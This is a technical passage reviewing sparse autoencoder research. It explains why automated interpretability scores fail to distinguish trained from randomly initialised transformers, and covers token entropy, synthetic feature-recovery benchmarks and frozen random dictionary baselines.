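The SAE for the shuffled network had many latents that fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others fired on parts of a recognisable kind of text, such as computer code, but Bricken and colleagues found no explanation that made much sense for these. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the token distribution alone can provide.

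They reached this conclusion by reading the features. Heap and colleagues report that auto-interpretability scores in the same study also separated the trained one-layer transformer from the random one. The scoring test was demanding. Claude, the language model that wrote the explanations, had to predict a feature's activation on 540 tokens, and half of the examples covered the feature's whole range of activation strengths. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and real activations, so an explanation that fitted only the strongest activations would score lower.

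Bricken and colleagues also made an argument that does not need a random network. An SAE is trained only on the MLP's activations, with no information about what the rest of the network does with them, so if a latent has a sensible effect on the network's predictions, that effect must come from the network. For example, one latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Setting this latent to zero made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters. A network with shuffled weights cannot pass this test because it makes no sensible predictions.

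### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues ran the comparison on much larger networks, the Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model.

| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Trained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
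| Step-0 | Initial random values | Initial random values |
| Control | Trained | New random vector each time a token appears |

The step-0 version is the most direct test of whether a high score requires training, because no part of it has been trained. The re-randomised versions draw their weights from a Gaussian distribution with the same scale as the trained weights. They match the trained weights slightly less closely than shuffled versions do, because shuffling also preserves any unusually large weights.

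Comparing the two re-randomised versions shows how much the trained embeddings contribute. Training tends to give related tokens similar embeddings, so a network that keeps its trained embeddings could support latents for groups of related words even though its layers are random. When the embeddings are random too, each token still has its own fixed vector, but these vectors contain no information about which tokens are related.

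Unlike the other random versions, the control keeps the trained layers and removes the information in the input. The word "small", for instance, has a different vector each time it appears, so the network cannot recognise it. The latents can respond to patterns in the noise, but no explanation based on the text could predict those patterns, so the AUROC should be about 0.5.

The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of web text and other material from the RedPajama dataset. They covered every layer in the smallest models, every second layer in Pythia-1B and every fourth layer in Pythia-6.9B. With 64 latents for each of the 4,096 entries in an activation vector, each SAE for Pythia-6.9B had 262,144 latents. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing, in which a model judges whether the marked tokens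 activate the latent.

### Similar scores from trained and random networks

In Pythia-6.9B, the ROC curves for the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Results were similar for detection, in which the model judges whole snippets. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control.

Heap and colleagues also published the individual scores of two randomly sampled latents from each of eight layers of Pythia-6.9B, for every version. The average AUROC of the 16 latents is 0.85 for the trained model, 0.84 for the step-0 version, 0.87 for both re-randomised networks, and 0.49 for the control. Sixteen latents are too few to rank the first four versions, but all four clearly score higher than the control.

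The control's latents scored at chance even though its layers had all the trained weights, while networks with entirely random weights scored well. Trained layers were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. All the networks that scored well had a fixed vector for each token, which the control lacked.

However, the control sets a low standard. Its activations depend on noise unrelated to the text, so a score near 0.5 mainly confirms that the scoring procedure does not give good scores to such activations. The random networks are much closer to the trained model than to the control, but this does not show that they are equal to the trained model.

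The reconstruction measures showed a broadly similar pattern. Explained variance was often far lower for the control than for the other versions. The control's reconstruction errors tended to grow with depth, while those of the other versions shrank. Heap and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise has the least structure for an SAE to use and is therefore the hardest input to reconstruct.

The re-randomised networks resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 network did. The difference was clearest in the larger models, in the sum of the latents' activations, which a ReLU SAE's sparsity penalty is meant to keep small. This is likely because re-randomisation preserves the scale of the trained weights. A researcher who used only the step-0 network as a control might mistake this effect of scale for evidence of learned features.

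One common measure does not work for random networks at all. To find out whether a reconstruction keeps the information a network needs, researchers substitute it for the real activations and measure how much worse the network becomes at predicting the next token. Let L be the network's normal loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ its loss when the activations are set to zero. The relative damage is

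(L_SAE − L) / (L₀ − L)

For the main SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity*, this ratio was 21%, so the SAE recovered 79% of what the MLP layer contributed to prediction. In a random network, an SAE has almost nothing to recover. Assigning equal probability to 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of Pythia's vocabulary, gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. A random network's loss will be about this high whether it uses its real activations, the SAE's reconstructions or zeros, so both differences in the ratio are too small to be meaningful.

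Heap and colleagues therefore interpret this measure only for the trained models, where their SAEs performed about as well as others in the literature. That performance matters because poor SAEs on the trained models could also have made the versions look alike.

### What the latents respond to

Individual latents show how a random network can get such scores. One latent in layer 12 of the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B fires on the word "trainers". Its three strongest examples are about simulation equipment, Asics shoes and coaches at a tennis club, and its activation is between 13.0 and 13.1 on all three. The latent detects the word regardless of its meaning. Llama's explanation mentions people who train others, but also units of measurement and technical abbreviations.

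A latent in layer 20 of the network with re-randomised weights and embeddings fires on "Stark" in the town of Starkville, the lighting firm Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. Llama's explanation was that it responds to people or entities with authority over something. In layer 28 of the version with trained embeddings, another latent fires on the ampersand. Llama's explanation of that latent was correct and had an AUROC of 1.000, the highest possible.

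Some explanations scored well without describing anything a person would call a concept. Llama explained one latent, from a network with random embeddings, as responding to a set of nouns that includes "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", and this explanation had an AUROC of 0.915. The test measures only whether an explanation predicts the latent's activations, so a list of unrelated words can score well.

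A high score did not guarantee that an explanation fitted the latent's strongest examples. Llama explained another latent as responding to polite expressions of gratitude, and this explanation had an AUROC of 0.946. But the published examples show the latent firing on the letters "cou" in "couple" and in the French words "parcourez" and "découvrir". The latent may also fire on words of thanks in other passages, or the scoring model may have used some other clue.

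The trained model has simple latents too. One in layer 4 fires on "black", with an AUROC of 0.993, and its examples include *The Black Arrow*, Black America and the Black Panthers. Other latents, in the later layers, respond to patterns that no single token could identify. One in layer 16 fires on numbers in European addresses and official documents, with an AUROC of 0.957. Another, in layer 20, fires on parts of the names of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Llama described it as responding to parts of surnames, which misses what these people have in common, but the score was still 0.900.

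For some trained latents, the explanation seems to be the main problem. All five published examples of one layer 28 latent are about the company Procter & Gamble, but Llama described the latent as responding to short fragments of words, and the AUROC was 0.713. Ranking latents by score would therefore put the random network's ampersand latent above the Procter & Gamble latent, although only the latter appears to involve knowledge of a particular company.

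### Token entropy

To measure this difference across many latents, Heap and colleagues calculated the *token entropy* of each one. They took the examples that activated the latent most strongly and added up its activation on each distinct token. Dividing by the total gives a share pₜ for each token t, and the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

If a latent fires only on "trainers", that token's share is 1 and the entropy is 0. With logarithms to base 2, a latent with 90% of its activation on one token and 10% on another has an entropy of 0.47, and a latent with its activation spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. The published values appear to be on a smaller scale, since latents that fire on many unrelated tokens have an entropy of only about 0.5.

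For each version of Pythia-6.9B, the next table gives separate averages for the eight published latents from the earlier layers and the eight from the later layers.

| Version | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
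| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The entropy columns match what Heap and colleagues found in the full samples. In trained models, entropy rises with depth, which is expected if later layers represent things that depend less on the current token. In the random networks, entropy tends to be low and does not rise, so even the latents in the last layers mostly respond to one or a few tokens. In the control, entropy is high throughout because tokens have no stable vector for a latent to detect.

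In this sample, the trained model's scores also fall with depth, and in the later layers they are lower than those of the random networks. Eight latents per figure are too few to establish a difference of this size. If larger samples showed the same difference, the score would be misleading in these layers, because it would rate the random networks above the trained model.

Entropy alone does not identify learned features, since the control has the highest values. Plotting each latent's entropy against its score is more informative. In the random networks, the two are negatively correlated, so explanations tend to predict activations less well for latents that respond to more tokens. In the control, entropy and score are unrelated. In the trained model, the correlation is weaker than in the random networks, because some latents have both high entropy and a high score. These latents respond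 to many different tokens, but a short description can still predict their activations.

Among the published latents, none of the 48 from random networks has an entropy above 0.37, while nine of the 16 from the trained model are above 0.4. Three of those nine also have an AUROC above 0.85, including the latents for numbers and surnames.

Heap and colleagues present token entropy as a rough indication of how abstract a feature is. It can understate the abstractness of features that depend on context. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes an SAE with over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing. Such a latent would have an entropy near 0, like one that fires on every "the", even though it depends on the surrounding text. Low entropy is therefore compatible with learning, and the random networks' low average does not rule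 out that some of their latents depend on context.

Entropy can also be too high for a simple feature, because capital letters, plurals and the way a tokenizer divides words can spread the feature over several tokens. The calculation uses only the strongest examples, so it misses any other tokens on which the latent fires weakly.

Dictionary size also affects whether latents respond to single tokens. When Bricken and colleagues trained small SAEs on their trained transformer, many latents fired on every occurrence of a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. In larger SAEs, the latent for P split into separate latents for P in different contexts. Single-token latents can therefore appear because a dictionary is too small to separate the contexts, even if the network distinguishes them. A fair comparison of entropy needs dictionaries of the same size, which Heap and colleagues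 used for the five versions of each model.

### Model size, SAE quality and sampling

The results from the one-layer transformer and Pythia are more compatible than they first appear. Both studies found many single-token latents in random networks, and both found more complex features only in trained ones. Random versions of Pythia-70M also scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues see the earlier one-layer result as consistent with this trend.

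Size is only one possible explanation. The one-layer study used MLP activations, while the Pythia SAEs used the residual stream, through which a token's embedding can pass directly to later layers. The earlier scoring test also measured how well explanations predicted the strength of a latent's activation, whereas fuzzing only tests whether the marked tokens activate it, which is easy to predict for a latent that always fires on the same word. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most.

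It is also unclear why scores rise with model size. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger models' SAEs can have more specific latents because they have more of them. The SAE for Pythia-6.9B has eight times as many latents as the one for Pythia-70M. But when they varied the number of latents per dimension in Pythia-160M from 16 to 128, also an eightfold range, the measures remained stable and the versions stayed in the same order. This suggests that the number of latents is not the whole explanation.

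A more extreme test on Pythia-1B used an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four latents active at a time. This SAE was clearly worse than the standard SAEs by explained variance and by its effect on the model's predictions. Its auto-interpretability scores were still similar to theirs, so a researcher who relied on those scores would have missed how much less of the activations it captured.

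The score does fall when an SAE is badly undertrained. When Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on Pythia-1B with only 1 million tokens, its scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in deeper ones. Their standard 100 million tokens is also far fewer than the 8 billion activation vectors used in *Towards Monosemanticity*, so they trained SAEs on 1 billion tokens for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The results were qualitatively similar, so a shortage of training data probably does not explain why the trained and untrained versions of the models look alike.

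With 100 latents per SAE, the study could not reliably detect small differences in AUROC. Among the published latents from the trained and random networks, AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.11 within each version. The standard error is then about 0.011 for an average over 100 latents and about 0.016 for the difference between two averages. A difference of less than about 0.03 in a single layer would be hard to tell from chance, so the trained model could have a small but consistent advantage that was missed.

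Heap and colleagues measured variation between random seeds only for Pythia-70M, with five seeds. The gap between trained and random networks was relatively wide at that size and narrowest in Pythia-6.9B. Repeating the experiment on the larger model would take a lot of computing, since they estimate that the final experiments on it took 350 of the 435 hours of computing on a single A100 GPU. Without repeats, it is uncertain how much the scores of large random networks depend on the particular weights drawn.

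All the models also belong to one family, with the same basic design and training text. The result may also depend on the explaining model. Llama missed the connection with Procter & Gamble, and a better explainer might raise the scores of complex latents more than those of single-word latents, which would widen the gap in favor of trained networks. The type of data may matter too. Heap and colleagues point out that in chess, where a useful concept need not be rare, SAEs did considerably better on trained transformers than on random ones.

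### From interpretable networks to inadequate metrics

Heap and colleagues have changed the conclusion they draw from these experiments. In the first version of their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (January 2025), they concluded that latents from random and trained transformers were about equally interpretable, as measured by auto-interpretability scores. This conclusion assumes that the scores are a sound measure of interpretability, which makes the result a surprising finding about random networks.

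The version published at ICLR in 2026, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, draws a conclusion about the score instead, and its abstract limits the finding to "many settings". In this version, Heap and colleagues describe the usual SAE measures as useful but insufficient. They recommend that researchers routinely include random baselines and develop measures of how abstract a feature is.

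The evidence supports the second claim better. Latents with similar fuzzing scores can still differ, and token entropy shows that they do. The later version also states that some SAE features in trained models clearly come from learned computation. It leaves open the possibility that SAEs accurately describe random networks too. If a random network does little more than preserve or amplify the sparse structure of its input, a latent that fires on "trainers" could correctly describe a small part of that structure.

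The new title is still broader than the results. The scores somewhat separated trained from random networks in the smallest Pythia model. The study also used only a few of the available tests, omitting simulation, which is sensitive to how strongly a latent fires, and intervention scores based on how a latent changes the network's output.

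## Why a random network can yield plausible features

Most of the published latents from random networks fired on one token or a few. Such latents can arise as long as each token has its own fixed vector and the vectors of different tokens point in different directions.

### The single-token case

Suppose we give each of 50,000 tokens a random embedding by drawing 512 numbers from a Gaussian distribution. The cosine between two embeddings averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. Most pairs are therefore nearly at right angles, but each token will have a few somewhat closer neighbors among the other 49,999.

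Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the exact distribution for the closest one. With N random directions in D dimensions, the probability that no other direction has a cosine above x with a given one, ignoring signs, is

P = [F(x²)]^(N − 1)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of a Beta(1/2, (D − 1)/2) distribution. For 50,000 tokens in 512 dimensions, the closest other token has a cosine of about 0.19 on average. The usual shortcut, √(2 ln N / D), gives a slightly higher 0.21. Even the closest of the 1.25 billion pairs in the vocabulary would have a cosine of only about 0.27.

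A latent can respond to a single word even if the network is untrained. For example, a latent's encoder vector might point along the embedding of "trainers", with an offset that lets it fire only when the vector's cosine with a token's embedding exceeds 0.5. The cosine is 1 for "trainers" and far below 0.5 for every other token, so the latent fires only on that word, and the explanation "the word 'trainers'" predicts its activations perfectly.

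SAE training favors such latents. If the decoder vector also points along the embedding, one active latent rebuilds the whole activation vector, which is the sparsest possible reconstruction. An SAE with 32,768 latents cannot give each of 50,000 tokens its own latent, but it can cover the common ones. The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B had about five latents per token. In that model's 4,096 dimensions, a random embedding has a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with its nearest neighbor. Cleaner separation between tokens may be one reason scores for random networks rose with model size.

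### How token identity survives random layers

This calculation describes the input to the network, but single-token latents also turned up in late layers. The residual stream makes this possible because each layer adds its output to the running total instead of replacing it. After L layers, the activation vector for a token with embedding e is

h = e + g₁ + g₂ + … + g_L

where gᵢ is the output of layer i. Suppose the outputs add up to a vector at right angles to e and r times as long. The cosine between h and e is then 1/√(1 + r²), which is 0.71 for r = 1 and 0.45 for r = 2. The second value is below the threshold in our example, but it is still well above the overlap between unrelated tokens, so a latent with a lower threshold would work.

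Researchers train a separate SAE on each layer, so an SAE does not have to use the original token embedding. An MLP with random weights is a fixed function, so the same input vector always gives the same output. Much of what the layers add can therefore be the same each time a token appears, and a latent can align with the token's average activation vector at that depth. Attention is the main source of variation because it brings in information from other tokens. A single-token latent works as long as this variation is small compared with the distance between different tokens' activation vectors.

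The single-token latents that Heap and colleagues published have nearly constant activations, which fits this account. Even in layer 16 of the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B, a latent for "Fest" activates at between 10.4 and 10.5 in its three strongest examples.

### Sparse structure after a random matrix

The embedding example is an extreme case of superposition. We can write the input as x = Ez, where the columns of E are the 50,000 embeddings and z is a list of 50,000 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 at the current token. There are about 98 times as many features as dimensions, but only one is active at a time.

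Heap and colleagues make a more general argument that does not require the features to be tokens. Suppose an activation vector is a sparse combination of features plus some noise:

x = Dz + ε

Here the columns of D are the feature directions, z holds their strengths, and ε is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz + ε) = (WD)z + Wε

The result has the same form as the original. The feature directions are now the columns of WD and the noise has covariance WΣWᵀ, but z is unchanged. Each feature is therefore active on the same inputs, whether W is trained or random. The argument also holds with a residual connection, because x + Wx = (I + W)x, which is still a matrix times x.

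The argument shows that a sparse description exists, but not that an SAE can find it. If W shrank some directions almost to zero, features along them would be too weak to distinguish from noise. A large square Gaussian matrix causes limited distortion on average. It maps two orthogonal directions to two whose cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√m, where m is the number of output dimensions. For m = 512, this is 0.044, the same as the typical overlap between random embeddings.

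Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which the argument does not cover. If a ReLU network f has no bias terms, then f(ad) = a f(d) for any feature direction d and positive a, so when only one feature is active at a time, each feature still has its own direction in the output. When two are active, f(d₁ + d₂) generally differs from f(d₁) + f(d₂), so the sparse description becomes approximate.

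### Preserving or creating sparsity

To study nonlinear layers, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through MLPs with random weights. Their simplest example has three features in two dimensions. The feature strengths come from a Lomax distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. With their settings, one value in ten is above 9 and one in a hundred is above 99. On a plot of 10,000 samples, the points form arms along the feature directions. After the data passed through a random two-layer MLP, the arms were still visible and had fewer points between them, which suggested that the MLP had made the data sparser.

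They then tested this on a larger scale, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and five features active on average. First they confirmed that an SAE could recover the features from the original data. They measured recovery by *mean max cosine similarity*, which is the highest cosine between each true feature and any decoder vector, averaged over the true features. It was close to 1 for intermediate sparsity penalties, provided that the SAE had enough latents.

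This measure could not be used on the MLP's outputs because their true feature directions, if any, were unknown, so Heap and colleagues measured how sparse an SAE's latents could be at a given level of explained variance. Their control was Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation as the sparse data. At the same explained variance, SAE latents were much sparser on the sparse data than on the control before the MLP, but only slightly sparser after it. SAEs could describe the random MLP's outputs sparsely almost regardless of its input.

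Heap and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in GloVe, a public set of trained vectors for 400,000 words. The gap between the GloVe vectors and a Gaussian control was smaller than for the artificial data. Both sets of vectors became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

Heap and colleagues conclude that random networks may preserve sparse structure in their input, amplify it, or both, but leave open which effect matters more in transformers. The evidence for amplification is indirect. An SAE might do better on the MLP's outputs because the MLP created distinct sparse features, or because the outputs varied mainly along fewer directions, which made them easier to reconstruct. Explained variance and sparsity alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

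Amplification alone would also not explain the auto-interpretability scores, because sparse activations made from noise would have no connection to the text. The control version of Pythia, which received noise inputs, scored at chance.

The GloVe test used each word's vector only once, so it left out the repetition that makes single-token latents possible. Running text contains the same common tokens thousands of times. An untrained network's embeddings are themselves random draws, so a dataset containing each embedding once would look much like the Gaussian control. Sparse structure appears only when the tokens recur. Repetition together with the residual stream is therefore the better-supported explanation for the single-token latents, although amplification may make them easier to separate.

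### Testing SAEs against known features

The calculations so far concern features that are easy to find. To test SAEs on harder ones, researchers build artificial activations from a dictionary they choose, then compare that dictionary with the one the SAE learns.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Earlier tests had typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, while this one used 32 times as many, a ratio common in SAEs for language models. Each sample is

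x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ is a feature's direction, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength, which is usually close to 1. About 20 features are active in each sample. In one version, all features have the same probability of 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities range from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, with half the features active in fewer than one sample in 2,000.

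They tested four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, which matched the data. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit across a batch, so some samples can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the input from nested subsets of their latents, which encourages general features to form in the smallest subset.

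| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance, even though only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a decoder vector with a cosine above 0.8 in the BatchTopK SAE. With unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71%, but TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others, so a researcher could not have identified the better dictionary from the reconstruction scores alone.

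The unequal frequencies partly explain this. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent ones. We can calculate from the probability distribution that the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%. Missing more than half of the features therefore worsens reconstruction very little.

How strongly a feature fires also matters, because a feature contributes roughly its frequency times its squared strength to the variance. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes artificial data in which some features fire on 2% of samples with a typical strength of 1, and others on 20% with a typical strength of 0.2. The rare features contribute 0.02 each and the common ones 0.008, so an SAE that cannot represent both would gain more from representing the rare ones.

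Frequency cannot explain the failures in the version with equal frequencies. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each sample leaves less room for alternative solutions. They did not test this explanation separately.

The features in this experiment also interfere strongly with one another. In 100 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.1. If 20 features are active with strength 1, the projection onto an inactive feature's direction has a standard deviation of √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45. The projection onto an active feature's direction is typically about 1. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would exceed that value by chance, so a linear encoder with all the correct directions would still often choose the wrong latents.

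The recovery measure compares decoder vectors with true directions and does not account for when the latents fire. TopK's 99.9% therefore means that it learned almost the whole dictionary, but not that each latent reliably detected its feature.

### A larger synthetic benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a benchmark that measures both. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active. Unlike the features in the previous experiment, many depend on one another. Most belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent cannot be active together. For example, a "dog" feature can be active only if "animal" is active and "bird" is not. The features also have weaker random correlations.

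The SAEs in this benchmark have 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this shortfall because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents. They measured how well decoder vectors matched true feature directions, and treated each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best. The detector's *F1 score* combines precision, the share of its firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's activations that it detects.

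No type of SAE averaged above about 0.88. Supervised classifiers, which train on the true labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these features with a simple linear rule, but the SAEs, which train without labels, failed to find such rules. The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, because they also used a separately tuned threshold for each feature.

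*Matching Pursuit* SAEs provide the benchmark's clearest evidence against relying on reconstruction. They choose one latent at a time, subtract its contribution from the activation vector, then choose the next to fit what remains. They had the highest explained variance of the five types tested, but did poorly on matching directions and detecting features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and explained variance fell for every type except Matching Pursuit, where it rose even though the match with the true features got worse. The more flexible encoder was using accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstructions.

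Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four types on this benchmark, using mean max cosine similarity to measure recovery.

| SAE type | Explained variance, k = 20 | Similarity, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Similarity, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

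For comparison, 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.13. All the SAEs did better, but BatchTopK reached an explained variance of 0.891 with a similarity of less than 0.5. Every type recovered the features better with 100 active latents than with 20, although only 34 true features are active on average. Testing a single value of k, the number of active latents, can therefore be misleading. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) instead tries 60, 90 and 120 active latents on data with about 60 active features and reports the best result for each SAE type.

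The two teams disagree about which SAEs are best. Matryoshka SAEs came last in this table, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs matched and detected features better than any other type they tested. The teams used different measures. Mean max cosine similarity averages over the true features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over one-to-one matches between latents and features. They also found that Matryoshka SAEs had many inactive latents when few could fire at once, and changed the training to reduce the problem. They did not include plain TopK, so their results do not test its lead in the table. Both teams found that explained variance was a poor guide to feature recovery.

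### Why reconstruction does not identify the dictionary

One reason is that different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which two features are always active together. No method that relies only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose their directions are f₁ and f₂ and their strengths are always equal. The data then contain only multiples of f₁ + f₂, so one latent in that direction reconstructs them perfectly. This description is also sparser than the true one, which needs two latents.

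Hierarchies cause a similar problem even when the features can be separated in principle. Suppose "animal" is active on 10% of tokens and "dog" on 2%, and only when "animal" is active. Two dictionaries fit these data perfectly.

| Dictionary | Latents active on "animal" alone | Latents active on "dog" | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" and "dog" | 1 | 2 | 0.12 |
| "animal" and "animal + dog" | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

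The second dictionary uses fewer latents, so a sparsity penalty favors it. But its "animal" latent does not fire when the animal is a dog, so it misses a fifth of the cases in which it should fire. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. Someone who reads the latent's strongest examples would probably label it "animal" and not notice the exceptions.

Mathematicians have found conditions under which a sparse description is unique. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mentions low *mutual coherence*, which means that no two directions in the dictionary have a large cosine. It adds that little is known about whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet such conditions. Even with the correct dictionary, an ordinary SAE's nearly linear encoder may be too simple to find the right latents, as the interference in 100 dimensions also suggests. Korznikov and colleagues accept that classical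 theory predicts a gap between reconstruction and recovery, and they present their experiment as confirming that prediction.

According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs can fully recover features that are extremely sparse and do not overlap. Otherwise, the SAE shrinks or loses some features. Token identity in an untrained network comes close to meeting these conditions, because each position has exactly one token. Features that depend on context or belong to hierarchies are further from meeting them. If this theory carries over to real models, SAEs will be most reliable for the simple features that random networks also have, and less reliable for many that only training can produce.

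### How far synthetic results reach

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a minimum standard. Its features are linear directions by design, which matches the assumption behind SAEs, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar argument about their own data, in which features are active independently of one another. They expect realistic correlations to make the problem harder.

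That argument covers only one source of difficulty. Another is interference between active features, which we can estimate as √(k/D) for k active features of equal strength in D dimensions. This is the typical projection onto an inactive feature's direction, compared with about 1 for an active feature. The table also includes *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), which tested a different training algorithm, GBA, on sparser data.

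| Data | Features | Dimensions | Active | Interference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random token embeddings | 50,000 | 512 | 1 | 0.04 | Every token separable, by calculation |
| Heap and colleagues, artificial data | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.14 | Near-perfect recovery with a suitable penalty |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | 4,096 | 128 | 3 | 0.15 | Nearly all features recovered by GBA |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 | F1 score of at most about 0.88 |
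| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | 7–43% recovered with unequal frequencies |

In the table, the experiment with the lowest recovery also had the most crowded data, but the settings differ in many other ways, so this does not show that interference caused the failures. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on vectors with 2,304 entries, with 80 to 320 latents active. If those were the true numbers of active features, interference would be between 0.19 and 0.37, less than in their artificial data, though recovering features from real activations could be harder for other reasons.

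Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the number of features in a real model, their correlations, their hierarchy and the amount of superposition are all guesses, and that some concepts may not correspond to single directions. Still, their benchmark reproduces several patterns from SAEs on language models, including Matryoshka's good feature scores despite poor reconstruction, which gives some reason to trust it. An artificial dataset can show that an SAE can have high explained variance and still learn a wrong dictionary, but it can't be used to measure what share of a real model's features an SAE has missed.

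Rankings of SAE types on artificial data may not carry over to real activations. TopK recovered far more features than other types in the artificial data, but on activations from Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts were competitive with the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's earlier advantage came from the simplified data.

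## Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers cannot count how many of them an SAE has recovered. For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues therefore froze part of the SAE at random values and measured how much worse it became. If a dictionary is meaningful because of its learned vectors, an SAE with random vectors in their place should do much worse on the usual tests. Only the dictionary has random parts in these experiments, and the language model is always fully trained.

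### Three ways to freeze an SAE

A *Frozen Decoder* SAE keeps its random decoder vectors. Training can still change when its latents fire, but in practice only in ways that improve the reconstruction. Adding a multiple of a decoder vector dᵢ improves the reconstruction only on tokens whose activation vectors extend along dᵢ, so training tends to make latent i fire on those tokens.

A *Frozen Encoder* SAE instead keeps its encoder vectors at their random initial values, so training can adjust only each latent's threshold and what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

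In the *Soft-Frozen Decoder* baseline, the decoder vectors start at random values and can change during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A vector that moves past this limit is projected back to it. The encoder is trained without constraints.

Korznikov and colleagues tried two kinds of random vector. *Isotropic* vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. *Covariance-matched* vectors come from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so they tend to point in directions along which the activations vary a lot. Because covariance-matched vectors contain some information about the trained network, they are a stronger baseline than the plain random directions of earlier studies. The main results use the kind that worked better for each baseline, which was covariance-matched for the Frozen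 Decoder and isotropic for the other two.

The SAEs were trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B (layers 12 and 19 of 26) and Llama 3 8B (layer 16 of 32), using 500 million tokens of web text for each SAE. Their *expansion factor*, the number of latents per residual stream dimension, was 32, which gives 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The main comparisons use BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with an average of 160 active latents per token.

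### Sparse probing and causal editing

Korznikov and colleagues compared the SAEs on explained variance, auto-interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For auto-interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, using up to 15 strongly activating passages per latent. A second copy of the model then used each description to sort 100 new passages, 50 of which activated the latent. The score is accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5. The other 50 passages were random, so a description of a broad topic could be enough to sort them.

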